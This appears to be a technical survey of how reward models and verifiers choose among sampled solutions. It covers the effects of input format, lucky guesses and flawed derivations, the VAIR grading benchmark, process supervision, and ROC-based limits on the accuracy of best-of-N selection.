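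Results with a stronger generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, are weak evidence either way because selection improved its accuracy by only about two points. It averaged 64.4% without selection and 66.5% with best-of-16 selection by the smallest reward model. Deleting the question lowered the average to 66.1%. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it raised accuracy slightly at all three values of N, which is more likely to be noise than a real benefit.

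These experiments show that small reward models from 2024 could do much of their sorting from the solution's text alone, though the models may still have used the problem when it was included.

### Keeping the format fixed

Deleting the question can also change the format of the input. Many reward models are built on chat models, whose input is normally a user's message followed by an assistant's reply. If a program sends only the solution, the reward model may receive it as the user's message.

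Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, separated the two effects. They sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of the 500 MATH problems and had two reward models score the same answers with four kinds of input. One input contained only the answer, sent as the user's message. Two others kept the normal format but replaced the question, one with "[Question omitted]" and the other with the question from a different problem. The table gives rank accuracy, which measures how well the scores place correct answers above wrong ones. Random scores would give about 0.5.

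| Input | Tulu-3 8B | Skywork 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | 0.812 |
| Placeholder and answer | 0.698 | 0.792 |
| Another problem's question and answer | 0.613 | 0.639 |
| Answer alone, as the user's message | 0.581 | 0.799 |

For Tulu, sending the answer alone lowered rank accuracy by 0.160, but replacing the question with a placeholder lowered it by only 0.043. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of format. Sending the answer alone was also the only one of Tulu's four conditions in which accuracy clearly fell at large N. Neither change had much effect on Skywork. Xu and colleagues gave their reward models an empty question, so a change of format may also explain some of the loss they measured.

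With the placeholder, both reward models kept most of their ability to rank answers, which agrees with the finding that the solution's text is often enough. With the swapped questions, every answer was wrong for the question shown, but both models still ranked the answers that were correct for the original question above the others more often than chance. A score based only on whether an answer solves the question shown would not favor those answers, so part of the score must depend on qualities that a solution has whatever the question is, such as sound arithmetic or a tidy finish.

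### The look of the solution

Some of these qualities have little to do with correctness. Gui and colleagues found that the top-scoring 1% of answers under Tulu with the normal input put their final result in a box 8.4 percentage points more often than the rest. These answers were also about 2% shorter, so their high scores did not come from a preference for long answers, a known weakness of many reward models.

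The results for programming were different. On a set of Python tasks, six reward models did worse than random choice in the top eighth of their scores. Gui and colleagues compared the wrong programs in that top eighth with other wrong programs. The high-scoring ones were about 13% longer, more often came with explanatory prose outside the code, and were slightly more likely to run without syntax errors and to include a description of the function, but they contained fewer examples and checks. These correlations don't show that polish caused the high scores, but they do show that the high-scoring wrong programs were not the obviously wrong ones.

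*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a solution changed the scores of two process reward models by less than 0.1 in most cases. Corrupting the logic had less consistent effects. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B kept giving high scores when a solution was paired with the question from another problem. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B penalized that mismatch strongly but responded more weakly to false assumptions inserted into the steps.

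Generative verifiers write out their reasons, so researchers can check whether a correct verdict was reached for good reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*) took pairs of responses that experts had compared and broke the experts' explanations into separate points. They asked 19 language models to choose the better response and list five reasons, and another model counted how many of the experts' points those reasons matched. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' points.

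In one pair, a user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models chose the response that kept to the limit. The o3 model noted that the other response was too long. The o3-mini model credited the chosen response for its emoji and for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters. A response with the same heading and longer ads would presumably have earned the same credit. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' points, but the rest of their reasoning was not necessarily bad, because a judge can have a good reason that the experts left out.

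### Right answers reached by flawed reasoning

A solution can reach the right answer through a flawed derivation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this a lucky guess in *PRIME*. Their example is a solution that uses the formula for circumference, 2πr, to find the area of a circle of radius 2, and gets the right answer because both are 4π. They collected responses from several models to 2,500 prompts in science, engineering and mathematics, and human annotators found that 17% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation.

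The problem is worse on competition mathematics. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had graduate students with competition experience check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 problems with a definite final answer. The models gave the right answer to 80.1% of the problems, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. The two figures are linked by the share of right answers that rest on sound reasoning:

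$$P(\text{sound}) = P(\text{correct})\times P(\text{sound}\mid\text{correct}) = 0.801\times 0.496 \approx 0.397$$

On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, none of them by sound reasoning. The annotators applied the strict standard that is normal in an olympiad, failing any solution that spotted a pattern in a few cases without proving it. The missing proof would not matter to someone who only wanted the final answer.

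Best-of-N selection raises the first factor in the formula if the reward model is good at recognizing right answers. It raises the second only if the model also scores sound solutions higher than unsound ones with the same answer. If the model doesn't distinguish between them, about half of the returned solutions would be unsound on problems like these, even if every answer were right.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions by the kind of flaw. They studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for right final answers and found six recurring kinds:

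- generalizing from a few cases, such as testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring a rule for all n
- an error that doesn't matter for the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|
- skipping a necessary check, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 (the most common kind)
- assuming something unproven that happens to hold, such as that a triangle is equilateral
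- numerical coincidence, as in "canceling" the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4
- a "miracle step", where the right expression suddenly appears after steps that don't lead to it

A model may produce a miracle step, a jump to the right answer that its reasoning doesn't support, because it remembers the answer from training. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without showing any steps and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of those on which its reasoning had another flaw.

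Larger models make such errors less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The rates should be lower on ordinary questions, because they chose these for being prone to the problem.

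Flawed solutions also inflate coverage, since it depends only on final answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the small model's coverage kept rising as Mang and colleagues drew more samples. When they counted only solutions with sound reasoning, coverage was much lower and seemed to level off at about 64 samples. A user who needs a valid derivation may therefore gain little from sampling beyond that point, even while coverage based on final answers keeps rising.

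### Grading solutions when the answer gives no clue

Most tests of verifiers can't tell whether the verifier checked the reasoning or only recognized the right answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset in which recognizing the answer doesn't help. They call it VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". It contains 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems, all with the expected final answer and one of four planted flaws:

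- **Missing premises:** the question lacks a fact that the solution uses, so nobody could solve it as written.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** the steps are in random order, so some rely on results that come later.
- **Missing reasoning:** an essential step is absent.
- **Circular reasoning:** the solution asserts the answer in academic-sounding language without deriving it.

A language model wrote the circular solutions, and the researchers checked every item by hand. Graders scored each solution from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning entirely correct. A grade counted as accurate if a flawless solution got 3 or a flawed one got less. Two control sets contained 861 solutions each, one with valid reasoning and right answers and the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. The graders also solved the original problems.

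Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the problems. They graded at least 90.5% of the flawless solutions and 97.4% of the wrong-answer solutions accurately. On the VAIR solutions, their accuracy was much lower:

| Model | Accuracy on VAIR |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
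| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| o1 | 25.2% |

GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The models caught most circular solutions, but many had trouble with shuffled ones, and all did poorly when a step was missing. They also did worse on harder problems. When a model identified a flaw, it usually gave 0 or 1 point, so the low accuracy comes from missed flaws rather than lenient scoring.

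Sun and colleagues tested whether the wrong-answer solutions were easy to spot because a language model had written them in its own style. They had the same model write 240 new ones that copied the style of the original solutions. Five of the reward models still caught between 89% and nearly 100% of them.

In a similar test, 195 people in the United States each attempted three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 83.1% of the flawless solutions, 80.3% of the wrong-answer solutions and 74.5% of the VAIR solutions. The gap between solving problems and grading VAIR solutions was therefore 6.3 points for people, compared with at least 11 for the best model. The two best models still scored higher than the participants, even though the models' test included harder problems. People also spent less time grading a solution than solving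 a problem, while the models wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems.

### Confirming the answer instead of checking the steps

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the failure to what they call answer confirmation bias, in which a model finds the right answer in a solution and then accepts the reasoning that comes with it. They offer three kinds of evidence.

The models' written reasoning often follows this pattern. In one problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that the stops are 25 miles apart without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 noted the missing subtraction but assumed the student had done it mentally, and accepted the solution. Sun and colleagues used another language model to classify many such assessments. On VAIR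 solutions, graders often solved the problem themselves before looking at the steps, and often either missed the flaw or excused it. They rarely made such excuses for solutions with wrong answers. The classifier agreed with human labels in about three quarters of 100 cases, so these patterns are approximate.

The second kind of evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. Sun and colleagues trained one to tell valid from invalid reasoning, using solutions that the open model GPT-oss-20B had graded correctly. The probe was right 89% of the time on new solutions of that kind, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly graded as valid. Because the model's verdict was correct in every training case, the probe may have learned to predict the verdict rather than the validity of the reasoning.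 However, a second probe whose training data also included wrongly accepted solutions still did little better than chance on them. The model's activations therefore did not distinguish these solutions as flawed, at least in a form a linear probe can detect.

Finally, Sun and colleagues took VAIR solutions that a model had accepted, added 1 to the final answer, and recorded the model's activations at the altered answer. They then inserted those activations while the model read the original solution. In four open models, this reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, and the models' assessments contained more criticism of the reasoning and fewer excuses for it.

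The intervention shows that verdicts depend heavily on the final answer. It is weaker evidence that a right answer hides other flaws, because a solution whose answer is off by one is wrong, and a careful grader would reject it whether or not it had detected a missing step. The change in the written assessments fits the claim about hidden flaws better, but it depends on the same approximate classifier.

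### Flaws and grading standards

Some of the planted flaws are arguably not errors. Many teachers would give full marks to the solution about Henry's ride, because the missing subtraction is obvious. The instructions for graders list "logical leaps" as a fault, but none of the six worked examples includes a solution with a missing step. The human participants were also close to chance on these solutions. Low accuracy on missing reasoning may therefore reflect disagreement about how much a solution must spell out.

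The objection has less force for shuffled solutions. One of the worked examples has its steps in the wrong order and gets 1 point, with an explanation, yet many models gave full marks to shuffled solutions. GPT-5.4 called the order of one of them "not ideal" and found no real flaw in the solution. The objection hardly applies to missing premises, since no reasonable standard allows a made-up number in place of one missing from the question. Sun and colleagues also gave the four open models a stricter instruction to reject any solution with a logical gap, even if its answer was right. These models still accepted many flawed solutions, so different standards can explain only some of the failures.

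How much a missing step matters depends on what the answer is for. It makes no difference to someone who only wants to know how far Henry rode, but someone who wants a proof, or who uses the score as evidence that every step has been checked, may end up with an incomplete argument.

### Flaws that models produce themselves

Sun and colleagues planted the flaws in VAIR, while those in the *PRIME* benchmark arose when models tried to solve problems. *PRIME* has 2,530 responses to college-level questions, and 18 experts judged the final answer and derivation of each. The verifier receives the question, the right answer and the response, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

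The best verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 88.6% of the responses correctly overall. Models did better if they reasoned before giving a verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 77.1% to 87.0%. But the overall figure includes many responses with wrong answers, which a verifier can reject by comparing them with the right one. The benchmark also reports results on only those responses that reach the right answer by a flawed derivation:

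| Verifier | Flawed derivations caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.1% |
| xVerify-9B | 11.9% |
| CompassVerifier | 4.7% |

The last two are specialized verifiers, designed to check whether a final answer matches the correct one, so they unsurprisingly pass most flawed derivations. The other figures are not typical rates either, because the benchmark was made hard by including only responses on which GPT-OSS-120B gave mixed verdicts over eight attempts. This excludes obvious flaws, which the model caught every time, and flaws it missed every time. The ranking is more informative than the percentages. Among the general-purpose models, the larger ones caught more flaws.

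### What process supervision was meant to fix

Process supervision means training a reward model on labels for whether each step of a solution is correct. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues hoped that it would show where a solution went wrong and avoid rewarding right answers reached by mistaken steps. The solutions their process reward model scored highest had the right final answer on 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for their outcome reward model. Because this test checked only final answers, it shows that step labels can help a reward model find right answers, but not whether the solutions it picks are valid.

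Step-level training does not always help a reward model choose answers. Xu and colleagues tested an outcome reward model and a process reward model from the same project, both built on Llama 3.1. With complete inputs and eight candidates, the outcome model did slightly better, at 35.2% against 33.0%.

The VAIR solutions test the original aim more directly. Sun and colleagues gave them to three process reward models and to Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. For the two process reward models that score each step, a solution passed if no step scored below 0.5. The most accurate of the four on VAIR, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. It caught 91% of the circular ones and 49% of those with a missing step. It also rejected about a fifth of the flawless solutions. For the flawed solutions it passed, the step scores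 stayed above 0.8 on average from beginning to end, much as they did for flawless solutions.

To see what this means for a set of candidates, suppose that half of the candidates with right answers have unsound reasoning, roughly as Guo and colleagues found. Suppose also that the process reward model does as well on them as it did on VAIR. It would accept 79.3% of the sound candidates and 32.2% of the unsound ones, so the share of sound solutions among those accepted would be

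$$\frac{0.793}{0.793+0.322}\approx 0.71$$

This is better than 50% but far from a guarantee. The calculation only covers whether solutions pass, and a sound solution could still rank above a flawed one when both do. VAIR doesn't measure how often that happens.

Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures but tested neither. First, a process reward model may judge each step mostly by itself, so a correct calculation gets a high score even if the solution hasn't yet established the numbers in it. Second, when step labels are based on how often a language model's completions reach the right answer, a faulty step can get a good label because a strong model fills the gap or puts jumbled steps in order as it completes the solution. The stronger the model used for labeling, the more of these flaws the labels may miss.

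Checking one step at a time can work better when the checker is also given the problem and the rest of the solution. Guo and colleagues built a system that gives a language model all of this and asks whether each step follows from what precedes it. A solution passes only if every step does. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the checker, this method had an F1 score of 83.4 for finding flawed solutions, compared with 75.9 when the model gave a single verdict on the whole solution.

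Process supervision has clearer support as a way to train generators. *PRIME* trained two Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, rewarding either all correct answers or only those whose derivations GPT-OSS-120B also approved. The stricter reward raised the average over seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the 14-billion-parameter one. However, the larger model's score on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

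Mang and colleagues trained a generator with a reward model that grades each whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps became 71% less common.

The same idea can improve the reasons that a generative verifier gives. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a verifier with a reward that required both the right verdict and reasons that matched the experts'. The share of matching reasons rose from 25% to 37%. On two benchmarks, the verifier also chose the better response more often than one trained on verdicts alone.

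These successes don't carry over directly to best-of-N selection. During training, the verifier in the *PRIME* experiment had the right answer for comparison, and Mang and colleagues' reward model had a rubric for each problem. A reward model that chooses among answers to a new question usually has neither. Improving the generator beforehand avoids this difficulty, because its candidates are then less likely to reach a right answer by a flawed route.

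## How verifier errors cap the accuracy of selection

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is correct, but it also produces more wrong candidates that the verifier could rate highest. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, can therefore approach 100% while the accuracy of the selected answer levels off far below it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) found that coverage kept growing as the number of samples increased over four orders of magnitude. Where a program could check the answers, the extra coverage directly improved results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one sample and 56% with 250.

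The results differed for mathematics problems with no such check. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalyzed the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had released for 128 MATH problems. For answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage reached 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer, stayed near 43%. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers the generation-verification gap.

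### A verifier that only accepts or rejects

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. All accepted candidates have the same score, so best-of-N selection picks one of them at random. If the generator answers a question correctly 30% of the time, 100 candidates include about 30 correct and 70 wrong ones. The verifier accepts about 27 correct candidates and 7 wrong ones, so the selected answer is correct with probability 27/34, or about 0.79. With 1,000 candidates, it accepts about 270 correct and 70 wrong ones, which leaves the probability unchanged.

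If the generator answers a harder question correctly only 1% of the time, 1,000 candidates almost surely include a correct one. But the verifier accepts about 9 correct candidates and 99 wrong ones, so the selected answer is correct with probability 9/108, or about 0.08.

| Candidates | Coverage at 30% | Selected accuracy at 30% | Coverage at 1% | Selected accuracy at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
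| 10 | 97% | 78% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% | 63% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 79% | 100% | 8% |

Write p for the generator's accuracy on the question, t for the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f for the share of wrong ones. A random candidate passes with probability q = tp + f(1 − p). If the system returns nothing when every candidate fails, Iyengar shows that it returns a correct answer with probability

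$$\frac{tp}{q}\,\big(1-(1-q)^N\big)$$

The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it quickly approaches 1. The first is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. (The table also includes the small chance of picking a correct candidate at random when the verifier rejects all of them.)

Real verifiers can be much worse than the one in this example. Iyengar examined eight language models acting as judges of Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. On a question with p = 0.3, a verifier with those rates could raise accuracy only to 44%, however many candidates the generator produced. A second judge would often make the same mistake as the first, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

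### The ROC curve and the limit for large N

Each acceptance threshold on a reward model's scores lets through a share T of the correct candidates and a share F of the wrong ones. The ROC curve plots T against F for every threshold, from the strictest at the bottom left to the top right, where every candidate passes. If the scores are random, T equals F and the curve is a diagonal line.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that the accuracy of best-of-N selection on a question depends only on N, p and the ROC curve for that question. To see why, take one wrong candidate, and let F be the share of wrong candidates that score at least as high. Any other candidate scores lower with probability

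$$\psi(F)=(1-p)(1-F)+p\,(1-T(F))$$

The wrong candidate wins if all N − 1 others score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). A randomly drawn wrong candidate is equally likely to have any value of F between 0 and 1. Averaging over F, and counting N candidates that are each wrong with probability 1 − p, gives

$$\text{accuracy}=1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF$$

When N is large, ψ(F)^(N−1) is close to zero unless ψ(F) is very close to 1, which happens only near F = 0. The result then depends only on the very highest scores. If the ROC curve leaves the origin with slope s, T(F) is about sF there, and ψ(F) is about 1 − (1 − p + sp)F. The integral is then about 1/(N(1 − p + sp)), so N cancels:

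$$\text{accuracy}\;\to\;1-\frac{1-p}{1-p+sp}=\frac{sp}{sp+1-p}$$

The slope s is the rate at which correct candidates reach the highest scores divided by the rate at which wrong candidates do. The formula requires independent candidates, a curve that starts at T = 0 and has a continuous slope near the origin, and scores that are either continuous or discrete with ties broken at random. For discrete scores, Dorner and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines. For the yes/no verifier above, the first line runs from the origin to F = 0.1 and T = 0.9, so s is 9 and the formula gives the same limits of 0.79 and 0.08.

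If a judge uses a coarse scale, selection can be no more accurate than the share of correct answers among the candidates with the top rating. If the judge gives that rating too often, selection becomes close to random. The 2026 paper *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives a hypothetical example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four its top score, a random pick among them has an expected quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best candidate.

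Accuracy approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows if some correct candidates score above every wrong candidate the generator could produce. The ROC curve then starts above the origin, at T(0) > 0. Suppose 5% of correct candidates score that high and p = 0.3. Each candidate then has a 1.5% chance of being one of them, so there is about a 95% chance that a set of 200 includes at least one. But a finite sample cannot establish that this condition holds, because a high-scoring wrong answer may not have appeared in it.

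### Hard questions need much better verifiers

The limit is easier to interpret as odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

$$\frac{\text{limit}}{1-\text{limit}}=s\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With unlimited samples, selection multiplies the generator's odds by s. The same verifier therefore leads to very different accuracies on easy and hard questions:

| Generator's accuracy p | Limit with s = 9 | Slope needed for a limit of 99% |
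|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99 |
| 30% | 79% | 231 |
| 10% | 50% | 891 |
| 1% | 8% | 9,801 |

A yes/no verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates has a slope of 231 if it accepts about 1 in 257 wrong ones. At p = 1%, it could accept at most about 1 in 10,900 wrong ones. Selection is therefore weakest on questions where a single answer is least likely to be correct.

This also helps explain why the gap tends to widen as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the chance of having no correct candidate falls exponentially with N on each problem, but the average across a benchmark can fall much more slowly, as a power law, because some problems have very low success rates. At large N, most of the new coverage comes from those problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 MATH problems that Iyengar studied.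 If a correct answer to one of them appears once in a thousand samples, a verifier with a slope of 9 selects a correct answer less than 1% of the time.

The slope can also differ between questions, so a benchmark average is not enough to calculate the limit. On GPQA, Iyengar found that the judges' rates of accepting correct and wrong answers both varied with question difficulty. Using benchmark-wide average rates roughly doubled the predicted benefit of a majority vote over nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, instead of a single verdict.

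### Small-N results don't determine large-N results

With two candidates, accuracy depends on the area under the whole ROC curve. This area, A, is the probability that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one. Best-of-2 selection succeeds if both candidates are correct, or if only one is and it scores higher:

$$\text{accuracy of best-of-2}=p^2+2p(1-p)A$$

Two verifiers' ROC curves can have the same area under them but different slopes at the origin. The verifiers then select correct answers equally often from two candidates, but at different rates from thousands.

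Measuring accuracy up to a larger N doesn't remove the problem, because changing the curve only where F is below some small δ changes best-of-N accuracy by at most (1 − p)Nδ. At p = 0.3 and δ = 1/7,000, that is at most one percentage point for every N up to 100. If the highest-scoring 1 in 7,000 wrong candidates outscore every correct one, accuracy approaches 0 as N grows. If some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, it approaches 1. These cases would be hard to tell apart in a test with up to 100 candidates. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if a verifier's accuracy has a limit below 1, two other verifiers can match its accuracy as closely as desired up to any chosen N, even though one has a limit of 0 and the other a limit of 1.

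If a verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, candidates with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores. Best-of-N accuracy then never declines as N grows, but accuracy at small N doesn't show whether it will level off below 1 or approach 1.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers. The verifiers were general language models that reasoned about an answer and then scored it from 0 to 10, not trained reward models. They sampled and scored 1,000 answers to each of a handful of GSM8K questions, estimated the ROC curves, and used them to predict accuracy. The predictions were close to the accuracy in simulated selection. Because the same answers were used for the estimates and the simulations, this confirms the formulas better than it shows how well a small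 sample would predict new results. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 but different accuracy at larger N.

The pattern also appeared on the full GSM8K test set, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as verifiers with few samples, but their performance diverged noticeably as the number of samples grew.

Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied 185 collections of scored answers and found that the median best-of-N curve came within about three percentage points of its highest value by N = 10. Guaranteeing that a curve won't change at larger N takes many generated answers, because a rare high-scoring answer can decide the outcome at the largest N. Any valid method needs at least on the order of K/ε generated answers to certify a curve up to K candidates with a margin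 of ε. Certifying one for up to 64 candidates on 100 MMLU-Pro questions took 79,133 answers.

Forecasts of accuracy with many samples can improve if they use the verifier's error rates as well as the accuracy measured with few samples. In one test, Iyengar estimated those rates from 32 labeled samples per task and predicted accuracy at up to 8,192 samples. The average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the results with few samples. That test suited the method because it simulated a yes/no verifier with controlled error rates. With real program tests on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the advantage shrank to about 0.6 points. For picking the highest-scoring software patch among up to 16, the power law was more accurate, with an error of 1.6 points against 3.3.

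### Stopping at the first accepted candidate

Rejection sampling, in the strict sense, draws candidates one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. Its accuracy is the share of passing candidates that are correct. It takes 1/(pT + (1 − p)F) draws on average, where p is the probability that a candidate is correct, T is the probability that a correct candidate passes, and F is the probability that an incorrect one passes.

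With the yes/no verifier from before and p = 0.3, rejection sampling averages 2.9 draws and is right 79% of the time. Best-of-3 selection uses about as many draws but is right only 58% of the time. It always draws exactly three candidates, even if the first one passes or none does, while rejection sampling draws until a candidate passes and then stops.

Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N selection on any question with a concave ROC curve, if its threshold is set so that it draws N candidates on average. Both methods approach the same accuracy limit as the number of draws grows, so rejection sampling gets there sooner but cannot raise the cap. On the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, rejection sampling did better at small sample counts, and best-of-N selection caught up at larger ones. In these tests, rejection sampling stopped after 25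 draws, and a question counted as wrong if no candidate had passed the threshold.

The number of draws varies from run to run, and generating candidates one after another takes longer than generating them in parallel. A threshold can also lower accuracy when each task gets only one attempt. In Iyengar's example, where a language model checked patches on SWE-bench Verified, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1% because the check rejected some correct patches. On CodeContests, where public tests served as the verifier, stopping at the first accepted program matched the success of a fixed sampling plan with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved tasks raised success by 0.56 points on average.

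The same cap can apply to reinforcement learning. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 to answers that score above a threshold and 0 to all others, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Dorner and colleagues show that as the penalty approaches zero, the best possible trained model produces answers with the same probabilities as rejection sampling at that threshold, so it has the same accuracy.

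### Verifier errors and distance from the generator

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, combine the verifier's errors with a limit on how far selection may move the output from what the generator normally produces. They call this limit coverage, but it is not the chance that at least one candidate is correct. If π is the distribution of selected answers and π_ref is the generator's own distribution, the limit β requires

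$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\le\beta$$

At β = 1, selection cannot change the distribution of answers. Returning only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator produces them, makes each one 1/p times as likely as before, so β must be at least 1/p. That is about 3.3 for p = 0.3 and 100 for p = 0.01.

Mukherjee and colleagues compare a sampling method that uses an imperfect verifier with the best distribution allowed under the same β. The difference in accuracy has three phases as β increases:

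- At first it grows, because the best allowed distribution improves faster than the imperfect method can.
- In the middle phase it can shrink, but only if the verifier accepts a smaller share of candidates than are actually correct.
- Finally it levels off, and loosening the limit further has no effect.

In the last phase, the difference is

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{q}\,(t-f)\right)$$

where q is again the share of candidates that the verifier accepts. For the yes/no verifier with p = 0.3, this gives 0.21. The best allowed distribution is always right at that point, so the method's accuracy is 0.79, the same cap as before.

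Youden's index, t − f, is a common measure of a yes/no test, but it does not determine the cap by itself. It is 0.8 both for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones and for one that accepts 80% of correct candidates and no wrong ones, but only the second has a cap of 100%. Drawing more samples, which takes more computation, can make up for rejecting some correct candidates, but accepting wrong ones limits accuracy however many samples are drawn.

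Simulations with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B followed the three predicted phases. The larger model had a smaller final difference because it was more accurate to begin with.

### Measured gaps

Newer measurements show that the gap varies widely between tasks. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports results for two ways of selecting among 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B, on four sets of factual questions. One used a probe, a small classifier that scores an answer from the model's internal activations, and the other used majority voting.

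| Dataset | Coverage | Highest probe score | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| NQ-open | 69.5% | 45.8% | 49.2% |
| EntityQ | 44.7% | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| SimpleQA | 24.6% | 7.4% | 7.7% |

On TriviaQA, sampling 32 answers instead of 16 raised coverage from 86.0% to 87.9% but left the probe's accuracy at 77.8%. On SimpleQA, the hardest of the four datasets, the probe chose a correct answer on fewer than a third of the questions where one was available. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which would be hard for any selector to recognize.

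The gap between coverage and majority voting also varies by generator. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) found that coverage with 32 samples exceeded majority-vote accuracy by 22.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10.8 points for Qwen3-4B.

The gap can be small even when the selector is poor. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) found that on GPQA-Diamond, a perfect selector could have improved on the first sample by only 3 points. In 87.5% of cases, all five samples gave the same answer, so selection couldn't change the result. One language-model selector lowered accuracy because it recovered only 5 of the 18 cases where switching to another sample could have helped, while replacing 15 correct first answers with wrong ones.

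*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the two bottlenecks by measuring the share of the possible improvement over a single sample that a selector achieves. In the MATH data that Iyengar analyzed, one sample from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27% of the time, majority voting reached about 43%, and coverage reached 98%. Voting therefore achieved 16 of a possible 71 points, or about 23%. A low share suggests that the selector is the main problem. If the share is high, further progress depends on generating correct answers to more questions.

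Selection came much closer to its upper limit on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle includes solved examples, so a program can run a candidate solution on them and compare its outputs with the known answers. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that, with five candidates per puzzle and two guesses allowed, choosing by performance on these examples reached about 95% of the level that perfect selection would have achieved. In most of the remaining failures, none of the five candidates was correct.

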